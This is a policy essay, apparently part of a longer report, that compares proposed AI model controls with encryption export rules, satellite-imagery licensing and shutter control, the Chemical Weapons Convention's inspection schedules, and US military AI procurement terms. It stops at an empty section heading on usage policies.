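The free-speech claim is strongest when researchers publish weights to communicate a result and weakest when a provider sells a closed model to one customer, because the sale contributes little to public discussion. Someone must also have standing to bring the claim, as Bernstein's defeat in 2003 shows. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball asking who outside the AI laboratories could sue.

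### What the old controls achieved and cost

The government believed the controls preserved its ability to read foreign communications, and the controls may have delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. Outsiders cannot easily measure this benefit. Clinton determined that officials could not disclose facts about foreign availability without revealing or implicating classified information. The State Department's treatment of Karn's book and disk suggests the controls were weak against a determined buyer, since a foreign programmer could buy the book and type in the code.

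The drawbacks of the controls are better documented. Junger told the court in *Bernstein* that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules. Another witness, Philip Zimmermann, had been criminally investigated after encryption software appeared on the internet. The Ninth Circuit also cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which vendors said they had reason to hide their dissatisfaction with the process because they depended on the officials who ran it. These accounts come from people who opposed the controls or had to comply with them, but they agree that the controls discouraged public debate.

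The controls also made software less secure. In the 1990s, US companies produced "export-grade" versions of web security software with deliberately short keys. Many servers kept accepting those keys long after companies could export stronger ones. In 2015, researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. An attacker between a user and a website could force the connection to use 512-bit export-grade keys, which were weak enough to break. The attacks also put Americans at risk, although the government had intended the weaker keys for foreigners.

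Restrictions on AI models could have a similar effect. If providers had to give foreign customers a version that was worse at finding software flaws, those customers would fix fewer flaws in programs that Americans also use. But a weaker model would not create a hidden fault in every connection, so the comparison supports caution about such versions but does not justify opposing controls in general.

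### How far the precedent applies to AI models

Encryption shows that the government can move a product from munitions control to commercial control as civilian use grows, even if it still considers the product dangerous, and that reporting can replace most individual licences. A similar licence exception for AI models could let a provider submit test results and security plans, wait 30 days, then sell to approved types of customer and report its sales. Officials could reserve full licence reviews for models with exceptional capabilities or for sales to sensitive government customers.

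An exception like License Exception ENC would be harder to run for AI. Key length is an exact number, and for a sound encryption method it indicates how much work a brute-force attack requires. Officials have no comparable measure for general-purpose models, because training compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. Under ENC, a company does not need a new classification for routine updates that leave the encryption unchanged. But even a little fine-tuning can change what a model does, so officials would need another test for when an updated model requires review.

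The harms also differ, because encryption mainly protects its users' messages, including those of criminals and foreign armies, while a model can help its user attack someone else. This weakens the argument for loosening AI controls simply because the product has become popular. Officials would also need evidence that safeguards work or that defenders can cope with the remaining misuse.

Controls on closed weights could achieve more than controls on encryption did. Many encryption algorithms were public, and a competent programmer could turn a published description into working software. A published description of a leading AI model is of little use without the chips to train it, so keeping the weights from a foreign buyer can delay the buyer significantly.

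When customers use an AI model remotely, on its provider's servers, officials could also require the provider to monitor use and report serious incidents after the sale. They lacked this option with encryption, because people who want to keep a message secret from everyone else need to encrypt it on their own device, and so need a copy of the software. The encryption rules instead mostly require reports about products and buyers.

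## Satellite imagery: a licence held by the operator

Encryption export rules apply when someone sends a product abroad or publishes it. Under US satellite law, however, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit needs a licence to operate at all, even if it sells only to Americans. That law is a close precedent for licensing an AI provider, since the satellite company sells information and keeps control of the machine that produces it.

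### Who needs a licence

Congress created the present system in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, now chapter 601 of title 51. Under the U.S. Code (2017), nobody subject to US jurisdiction may operate a private remote sensing space system, directly or through a subsidiary, without a licence. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing programme.

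*Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed rules for US persons anywhere and anyone who operates a system from the United States. The operator is whoever makes the final decision about what data the instrument collects. A company that mounts its camera on another firm's satellite and rents a third firm's ground stations therefore needs the licence itself, while a company that only resells the images does not need one.

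An American-owned applicant must disclose its majority owner, and any other applicant must disclose every foreign owner with a stake of 10% or more. All applicants must also describe the sensor's resolution, the orbits, the number of satellites and the location of their control centres. Each answer becomes a "material fact", and the licensee needs approval before doing anything that would change one. Commerce has 60 days to decide on a complete application, and must presume that the applicant will obey the rules unless it has specific, credible evidence to the contrary.

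A licensed operator must report a launch, the disposal of a satellite, its own insolvency or an anomaly (including signs of a security threat) within seven days. It must also confirm its material facts every year and admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice. If a government asks for images of its own territory, the operator must offer them on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids it.

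### Shutter control

Commerce can order some licensees to stop collecting images of an area for a time, or to stop distributing them. This order is formally a limited-operations directive, commonly known as shutter control. The Secretary of War or the Secretary of State must first determine that national security, international obligations or foreign policy require it. They follow a procedure in a memorandum between departments, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 960* (2017).

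Licensees subject to shutter control must be ready for an order at all times. They must have a contact person, protection against intruders, and the ability to encrypt satellite commands and any restricted data with keys of at least 256 bits. While an order is in effect, they must give inspectors immediate access.

An operator can appeal against many licensing decisions if they are arbitrary, unlawful or based on a clear factual error. But it cannot appeal to the extent that a decision involves military or foreign affairs, so it probably could not challenge most shutter orders this way.

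*Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, May 2026) describes shutter control as largely insulated from First Amendment challenge because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a news publisher. That conclusion is uncertain because a satellite company also publishes images, and the withdrawn *Bernstein* ruling treated a licensing scheme for code as a prior restraint. The government had never formally invoked shutter control when the article appeared, so the courts had no order to review.

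### The availability tiers

The previous rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Systems* (2017), did not sort satellites into tiers. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) introduced three, based on who else already supplies comparable data:

| Tier | Existing source of comparable data | Shutter control | Extra temporary conditions |
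|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source outside the US licensing system, such as a foreign company | No | No |
| 2 | US licensees only | Yes | No |
| 3 | None | Yes | Possible |

Data counts as available only if buyers other than governments can obtain it "readily and consistently". It counts as comparable if it is a market substitute, based on factors such as resolution, the range of light recorded and how often the satellite passes over.

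For a Tier 3 system, the Secretaries of War and State can ask for extra conditions. These last up to a year from when officials first obtain data good enough to judge the system. Commerce can extend them twice, for up to a year each time, and any further extension needs a personal request from one of the two secretaries. Commerce must aim for the least restrictive condition and consider whether the risk is specific and compelling, but it must accept the two secretaries' findings on these points as final. The test therefore depends heavily on the departments requesting the restriction.

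A system moves to a less restrictive tier as competitors match its capabilities. It can move to a more restrictive tier only if the operator requests a licence change, such as permission to use a sharper camera.

### One satellite and one model under the same test

Tern Imaging is a hypothetical American company whose satellites photograph any site once an hour, in enough detail to show objects 30 centimetres across. In this example, nobody else sells anything similar. Tern is in Tier 3. At the Department of War's request, its licence requires a 24-hour delay on images of certain military bases.

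Eight months later, another US licensee starts selling an equivalent service. Tern moves to Tier 2 and the delay ends, although Commerce can still order both companies to withhold images in a crisis. The next year, a South Korean company begins selling equivalent images to private customers. Tern moves to Tier 1, and Commerce can no longer order it to withhold images. If the South Korean company had sold only to governments, Tern would have stayed in Tier 2. It might also have stayed there if the South Korean company had taken equally sharp images but only once a day.

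Suppose a similar law covered AI, and Larkfield had a closed model that found software flaws better than any other. The model would be in Tier 3. If another licensed US provider offered an equal model by remote access, Larkfield's would move to Tier 2, and officials could still restrict both services. An equal open-weight model, even from an American developer, would move Larkfield's to Tier 1, because anyone could run a downloaded copy without a licence. A shutter order to Larkfield would push some users towards a model whose prompts no provider could monitor. For similar reasons, the 2025 entry for model weights exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

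The test would be harder to apply to Larkfield than to Tern. An open model might match Larkfield's on translation, office work and ordinary programming but find far fewer serious flaws. Most customers would consider it a substitute, but an attacker would not. Officials would therefore have to compare the models' ability to find such flaws, not just their average scores. They would also need to consider who could afford the chips to run the open model, since a model that is free to download may not be readily usable.

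If open models trail closed ones by only months, many closed models would reach Tier 1 before the first year of temporary conditions ended, so the tiers would mostly give defenders more time.

### The limit on imagery of Israel

In every tier, the 1996 Kyl-Bingaman amendment lets the government license the collection or distribution of satellite images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources. The Commerce Department publishes a resolution limit, and licensees may not distribute anything finer, including products they derive from the images.

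For about two decades, the limit was 2 metres. Commerce changed it to 0.4 metres in 2020, although a French company, Airbus, had been selling images at about half a metre for years. A car 4.5 metres long covers about two pixels at the old limit and eleven at the new one. The statute tied the limit to what the market offered, but the published figure changed only when officials made a new finding, so until then US companies could not sell images that their customers could buy from Airbus.

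An availability test for AI would need much more frequent updates. It would also work better if a provider could submit evidence of a rival product and officials had to respond by a deadline. The satellite rules already invite applicants to submit such evidence when Commerce assigns a tier.

### Purchases and requests in place of orders

When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in October 2001, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country at high resolution. The Pentagon bought all of the satellite's available imaging time there, so no other customer could get new pictures and the government did not have to issue a shutter order.

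Private arrangements have become common since then. CJR reports that two US companies, Planet Labs and Maxar (now Vantor), limited or delayed images of Gaza after the war began in October 2023. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit who could get images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would use them.

In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's account on Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a government programme that shares unclassified commercial imagery, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid to the country. The government had bought the images, so it could cut off a recipient without needing its regulatory powers. Vantor and similar companies then saw foreign governments take more interest in building their own satellite capabilities.

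The 2026 war with Iran led to much broader restrictions. On 6 March, Planet put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. It soon extended the hold to two weeks and added Iran, saying it wanted to prevent adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. On 4 April, Planet said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026). In an email to customers, it described the request as voluntary and addressed to all imagery providers. Vantor also restricted access, but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

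Planet restored access to about 250,000 images in July, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). In October, the imagery reseller Apollo Mapping reported in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas where it could not deliver high-resolution images had shrunk significantly. By November, however, restrictions had expanded to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to a New York Times report cited in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026).

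European officials restricted satellite images they controlled themselves. Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) quotes the EU as saying it was protecting European interests against possible threats. Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reports that an investigation found a 24-hour delay for images of Gaza and the West Bank.

The security case for a delay is sound, since a fresh picture can show an enemy where troops are or whether its last missile hit. Planet photographs most of the Earth's land every day, more often than any other commercial company, so a rival's occasional images cannot fully replace its own. The case for an indefinite hold is weaker. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem. Iran also had other sources,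 and in May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying it with images.

The restrictions made it harder to check official accounts of the war. Earlier satellite images had helped journalists show that a strike on an Iranian school, which killed 175 people, was probably American. Washington Post reporters later counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at US military sites using images released by Iran, which they checked against older Planet images and European ones. Reporters could therefore still document some of the damage, but they depended more on Iran, a party to the war.

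A request also avoids the limits on a formal order. In the 2020 rules, Commerce promised that restrictions would cover the smallest area for the shortest period necessary, and the rules give it no shutter control over Tier 1 systems. A voluntary request can be made to any company and cover any period, without a determination by a cabinet secretary. The companies may refuse, but the US government is their main customer, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. Kevin O'Connell, who has led Commerce's space office, warns that China could easily sell pictures of the same places.

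### How far the analogy goes

A model offered by remote access resembles a satellite in the ways that make a licence enforceable. The provider keeps the weights, sells the results and can close an account or stop serving a region, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models in June 2026. The definition of an operator also fits AI models fairly well. Larkfield would be the operator of its main model even on rented servers, because it decides what the model may do for customers. The copy on the defense ministry's closed network would have a different operator, and Larkfield could not carry out a shutter order there. Anyone who downloads open weights could become an operator, so a licence of this kind could not replace controls on transferring weights.

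The comparison is weakest on measurement. Tern can calculate its camera's resolution before launch, and the regulator asks for the calculation on the application form. Larkfield cannot list everything its model will be able to do, because users may discover new abilities after release. If every ability were a material fact, Larkfield might have to wait up to 60 days for approval of each update. A better licence would record test results for a few dangerous abilities and require approval only when a new version did substantially better on those tests.

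Shutter control is also easier to limit when the product is an image. An order can cover one stretch of coast for two weeks and leave customers elsewhere unaffected. An order to an AI provider would have to specify a subject or a group of users. The provider would then need filters that recognise the forbidden subject however a user phrases the question, or reliable identity checks. If neither worked, it might have to withdraw the whole model.

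A satellite image of a moving convoy may be useless to an attacker within days, but a model's instructions for making a weapon stay useful for years. A temporary restriction on a model therefore makes most sense while someone is repairing a specific weakness, such as a faulty safeguard or a flaw in widely used software. The order could then end when the repair is complete, which gives officials a clearer stopping point than a general concern about what the model might do.

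## Dual-use chemicals: control by purpose and quantity

US satellite law licenses the system's operator, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates a chemical according to why someone holds it and how much they have. Several writers have proposed the treaty as a model for AI because chemistry, like AI, has far more civilian uses than military ones.

### The general-purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties, according to *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. The treaty text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Any such chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon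 unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general-purpose criterion.

Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity, such as burning them as rocket fuel.

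A waterworks can therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but chlorine in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. Officials can check whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit the stated purpose, so they don't have to rely only on what a person says they intend. A laboratory that says it is doing medical research but holds a tonne of nerve agent fails this test, even if nobody can prove what it planned to do.

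### Schedules and thresholds

Inspectors cannot monitor every toxic chemical, so the Convention lists the most relevant ones in three schedules. The schedules determine which plants a country must declare and which ones inspectors visit, but according to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) explains that the schedules roughly reflect each chemical's commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare.

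| Chemicals | Declaration, per year | Routine inspection, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: former weapons and similar chemicals, with little civilian use | 100 g or more for research or medicine; any amount for protection | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
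| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes in total, or over 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to producing, processing or consuming a chemical, while those for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals apply only to producing it. No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

The last row covers plants whose products may be harmless. The US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* state that these declarations identify facilities capable of producing chemical warfare agents or their ingredients. This part of the system is closest to general-purpose AI because it monitors plants that have many possible uses and have not yet been misused.

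The criterion also covers chemicals that do not yet exist. A group of OPCW advisers warned in *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) that people could misuse AI tools to design toxic chemicals with less time and expertise, and that existing schedules may not capture some future threats. A new nerve agent would be illegal as soon as someone made it for use as a weapon. But no schedule would yet set a threshold for it, so routine inspections might miss it.

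### One plant from declaration to inspection

Cobb Valley Chemical, a hypothetical company in Ohio, plans to make 12 tonnes a year of an ink solvent starting next January. The solvent is listed in part B of Schedule 2, so production must be declared above 1 tonne a year and is subject to inspection above 10 tonnes.

The Commerce Department's regulations, at 15 CFR parts 710 to 722, apply the treaty's requirements to US companies. Cobb Valley must report its plans to the government, which must declare them to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. The declaration states the plant's location, capacity and expected output, and whether the solvent will go to customers at home or abroad. Within 90 days after the year ends, the government must also declare what the plant made.

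The OPCW must inspect the plant within a year of the first declaration. Its inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours, or longer by agreement. They check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted the solvent to weapons. They can examine tanks, pipes and waste equipment, read records and take samples. If the owner refuses entry, the US government can seek a warrant.

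Cobb Valley's records show how much solvent it should have left. If it started the year with 1 tonne, made 12 and sold 10, its tanks should contain 3 tonnes. If they contain only 2, the company must explain what happened to the other tonne.

If Cobb Valley cut production to 6 tonnes a year, it would still need to file declarations, but routine inspections would stop after three years. If it cut production to half a tonne, it would eventually have nothing to declare. At either level, making even a kilogram for a weapon would still be illegal.

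Inspections are lighter for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals. They last no more than 24 hours, and inspectors give 120 hours' notice. Each country can receive at most 20 of these inspections a year, or three plus 5% of its declared sites if that number is lower. A country with 1,000 such sites would receive at most 20, so most sites would go uninspected in any given year.

### Shared export lists

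Members of the Convention may transfer Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only to one another. Before sending Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the treaty, they must obtain a certificate in which the recipient states the quantities, end uses and end users and promises not to pass the chemicals on.

The Australia Group adds a second set of export controls. It formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Members agree on lists of weapons ingredients, biological agents, and related equipment, software and technology. The group is informal and has no inspectors. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides its own licence applications. In the United States, for example, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 1C350 covers many of the chemicals.

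Governments could create an AI equivalent of the Australia Group much faster than they could negotiate a treaty. Members might agree on which tested abilities make a closed model's weights sensitive, then each require licences for those weights. This would answer part of the objection to a unilateral US listing. But neither China nor Russia belongs to the Australia Group, and an AI group without China would leave out a major source of open-weight models.

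### Security at US chemical plants

Export controls do not stop someone from stealing chemicals from a plant. In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) to reduce that risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, later ran the programme.

Officials classified facilities as high-risk mainly by the quantity and concentration of the dangerous chemicals they held. By 2023, about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities counted as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, computer security and access to restricted areas. CISA was supposed to inspect each site every two years and could order corrections. It was also checking about 500,000 people against the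 government's terrorist watchlist.

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. CISA can no longer require reports, inspect sites or enforce security plans. ChemLock, a voluntary advice scheme, has taken over only part of the programme's work. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. GAO recommended letting companies voluntarily have their staff checked against the watchlist, but the department rejected the idea.

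CISA has not assessed how much less secure the sector has become. Its officials and the companies that GAO interviewed agree that losing the watchlist checks was the most serious effect. Companies cannot run these checks themselves because they have no access to the list.

CFATS is a useful template for protecting model weights because, unlike the storage conditions in ECCN 4E091, it applied inside the United States whether or not anyone planned to export the chemicals. A similar law would place direct safety obligations on Larkfield, which would have to report a model with certain dangerous abilities, write a security plan for its servers in Oregon, have the government vet anyone who could copy the weights, and admit inspectors.

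### What could stand for quantity

The Convention uses quantity to decide which plants to monitor and to help judge what a chemical is for. It is hard to find one measure for AI that could be used in both ways.

Training compute works best for deciding who must report, because a developer can declare it in advance, as Cobb Valley declares its planned output. ECCN 4E091 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to select models for licensing, and President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports on large training runs. But compute is weak evidence of purpose. Unlike a tonne of nerve agent, which is inconsistent with medical research, a training run of 10^26 operations is as consistent with a tutoring service as with a weapons programme.

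A model's measured capability is more like a chemical's toxicity than its quantity, so officials could assign each model to a schedule based on its test results. However, the chemical schedules generally impose lighter rules on chemicals with large commercial uses, and the most toxic chemicals have few such uses. A general-purpose model can be both extremely dangerous and extremely useful. Schedule 1 rules would end most of its civilian use, while the rules for unscheduled chemicals would subject it only to occasional checks.

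The number of users measures how widely a provider has distributed a model, but it is weak evidence of danger, since ten million people asking for recipes are less worrying than one group planning an attack. The computing power each customer uses to run the model would be more informative. If a five-person security firm says it is testing its own website but runs thousands of copies of Larkfield's model against banks, the scale does not fit the stated purpose. Comparing computing power with stated purpose comes closest to the Convention's test, although it would miss an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

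### What could count as a permitted purpose

Larkfield's purpose is to sell a model for almost any use, which is too broad to compare with a type or quantity. A purpose test would therefore have to apply to each customer or version. For example, a version without safeguards against biology questions might suit a government laboratory testing defences, but not a homework app.

Rules for software would need an equivalent of the Convention's exception for protective work, because a request to find a flaw can come from someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it. Larkfield could ask for proof that the customer owns the system or has permission to test it, then compare the customer's activity with that claim.

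These checks would work only if Larkfield provided the model through remote access, since it loses control of any weights it hands over. A chemical company also loses control of what it sells, but the buyer gets a limited amount and must come back for more. A purpose test for open weights would have to rely on what the developer knew at release, or on prosecuting users for what they did later.

### Weighing chemicals and copying weights

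The calculation at Cobb Valley works because removing a tonne leaves less in the tank, whereas copying Larkfield's weights leaves the original file unchanged. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a similar objection to comparisons with nuclear material, though it adds that the large size of frontier models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect.

Chemical accounts are imperfect too. According to the WTO, the Convention's members agreed on a definition of imports in 2008 partly because exporters and importers were declaring different quantities. Officials can still investigate such a discrepancy, but copying a model may not create one.

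For this reason, some proposals would control chips instead of weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that chemical weapons have no legitimate use, but many of the ingredients and plants used to make them do. It considers the Convention a model for governing computing infrastructure, which also has both beneficial and catastrophic uses. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. These checks could reveal a large training run or thousands of copies of an AI model running at once, but probably not one stolen copy on a small private system.

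### Who would inspect

The OPCW could not take on this work under its present powers. It cannot make an AI company submit its safety tests for outside review, as Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes but AI companies are not answering* points out. In *Double edged tech*, the Centre for Future Generations also doubts whether agreements on chemical and biological weapons could assess the abilities of general-purpose AI.

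Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new organisation modelled partly on the OPCW. They studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as bilateral treaties did. The proposed organisation would continuously monitor data such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked unusual.

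They also identify problems with the comparison. Chemical inspectors mostly check whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, while the Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, but senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an AI inspectorate would struggle to keep its staff.

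Staff turnover would make companies more worried about trade secrets. The Convention addresses this concern through managed access, which lets the inspected country cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If the country withholds something this way, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

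Much of this would work for AI. Inspectors could send Larkfield's model a set of test questions and record only whether it passed, without seeing its weights or training data. Checking how Larkfield trained the model would be more intrusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier work on one kind of cryptographic proof did not keep a model's architecture private, and many developers consider architecture highly sensitive.

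### Whether governments would accept it

The sharpest disagreement about the analogy concerns politics. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that governments found it easier to give up chemical weapons because these were unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones, whereas AI has extreme military and economic value. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) adds that verification depends on mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that the opportunity that opened late in the Cold War has closed.

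These are good reasons to doubt that rival powers would agree to give up military AI. They are less persuasive against a narrower treaty that leaves most uses unrestricted and forbids, for example, helping private groups make biological weapons, which governments share an interest in preventing. A national law based on the same design would not need a rival's consent.

Enforcement would still depend on powerful countries. Members of the Convention can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, citing a 2021 source, reports that none has taken place. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, writes that the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 over its violations, and that Russia's support for Syria helped block stronger measures in the UN Security Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual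 computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This could get inspectors to the site, but a national government would still have to shut down a dangerous model.

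## Contract terms and compelled supply

A government that buys a model can set conditions in the contract without listing the product or licensing the company. Suppose Larkfield sells its main model to the Department of War and installs it on a base in Virginia. Nothing leaves the country, so export law barely affects the sale. But Larkfield is now a government supplier, and the department may want to change Larkfield's usage policy, the list of things customers agree not to do with the model. In 2026, the department set out to remove such restrictions from its AI contracts. When Anthropic would not agree, the department threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute.

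### How a provider becomes a supplier

A company can sell to the US government by winning a contract directly, joining the General Services Administration's (GSA) catalogue of pre-negotiated offers, or going through another firm. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

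Most of what a provider sells fits one of two classes in procurement law, commercial products and commercial services. A commercial product is of a type that the general public or private organisations customarily use for non-governmental purposes, and its maker has sold, leased or licensed it to the public or offered to do so. It remains commercial after modifications that are customary in the market or minor ones made for the government. A commercial service is broadly one that companies sell competitively and in substantial quantities, at catalogue or market prices and on standard terms. The class also includes support for commercial products. Larkfield's weights would probably be a commercial product, and remote access to them a commercial service. A model that Larkfield built solely to steer torpedoes would be neither.

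Some military AI purchases instead use other-transaction agreements, which are contracts outside most procurement rules. The department uses them mainly for research and prototypes, and Congress allowed them partly to attract companies that do not usually work for the military. The two sides negotiate almost every term, and a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition if the first award was competitive. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2025) lists four "Frontier-AI" awards on 14 July 2025, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement of this kind, worth up to $200 million.

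A supplier may also need security approvals. Cloud authorisation officially confirms that a hosted service protects government data well enough for a given level of sensitivity. The civilian programme is FedRAMP, and the Pentagon adds its own impact levels. A facility clearance makes a company eligible to handle classified information after officials examine its owners, senior managers and security practices. Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation and approval for military impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

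These approvals impose duties to protect information, but an official can authorise a cloud service without knowing whether the model on it gives reliable answers about targets.

### Why vendors usually keep their own terms

When an agency buys commercial software, it normally accepts the licence the vendor offers to the public if it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. Taxpayers did not pay to develop the product, so the government has a weak claim to more rights than other customers get. Vendors might also refuse to sell if each agency could rewrite their terms. An agency still cannot accept some terms, such as an open-ended promise to cover the vendor's legal losses, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

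A usage policy can therefore become part of a government contract in the same way as a limit on the number of users, but neither the commercial classification nor the default rule guarantees this. An agency can say that a restriction does not meet its needs and negotiate a different licence or choose another vendor.

Custom work weakens the vendor's position. If the department hires Larkfield to develop a new military model, the department's rights in the software depend largely on who funded the work, and may include the right to use and share it for any government purpose. Anthropic's award was an other-transaction agreement, so its terms depended mostly on negotiation. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes growing tension between the department and AI developers in late 2025 over intellectual property and permitted uses.

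### The new clauses of 2026

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". LexBlog later noted that the department had not yet published the contract language.

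In the same memorandum, Hegseth made it a primary criterion for future purchases that vendors make their latest models available to the department within 30 days of public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A supplier could therefore have less time to test a new model for military work while also losing the right to forbid some of that work.

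GSA, which buys for much of the government, first proposed a similar clause in its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and intended it for all its solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. The clause would have overridden other contract terms on AI, including commercial licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). It also included a licence to use the contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract.

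GSA published a narrower version of the clause on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency dropped the sweeping licence and added protections for contractors. They would not have to disclose trade secrets in their documentation, and would get written notice and a chance to correct a problem before GSA ended a contract for cause. The new clause covers contractors that process government data through large language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) calls its data protection and intellectual property duties substantial. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

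If GSA adopts the June text, a civilian agency could buy Larkfield's model with the usage policy intact, while the Department of War would insist on removing the policy's limits on lawful uses. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 also directs military and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The agencies can do this for default, meaning the supplier broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no breach.

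Congress has so far concentrated on security. The defense authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to write security standards for the AI it buys, including for model weights, and to add them to its procurement rules. It also requires the department to exclude AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These provisions could oblige Larkfield to guard its weights better, but they do not settle what the department may do with the model.

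Later legislation might narrow an "any lawful use" clause without any change to the contract, because a use banned by statute would no longer be lawful. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on one committee's approval of the rules in July. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the authorisation act for fiscal 2027. An internal policy offers less certain protection, since the Pentagon can revise it. NSPM-11 orders an update of the department's main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

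### Usage policies, refusals and monitoring

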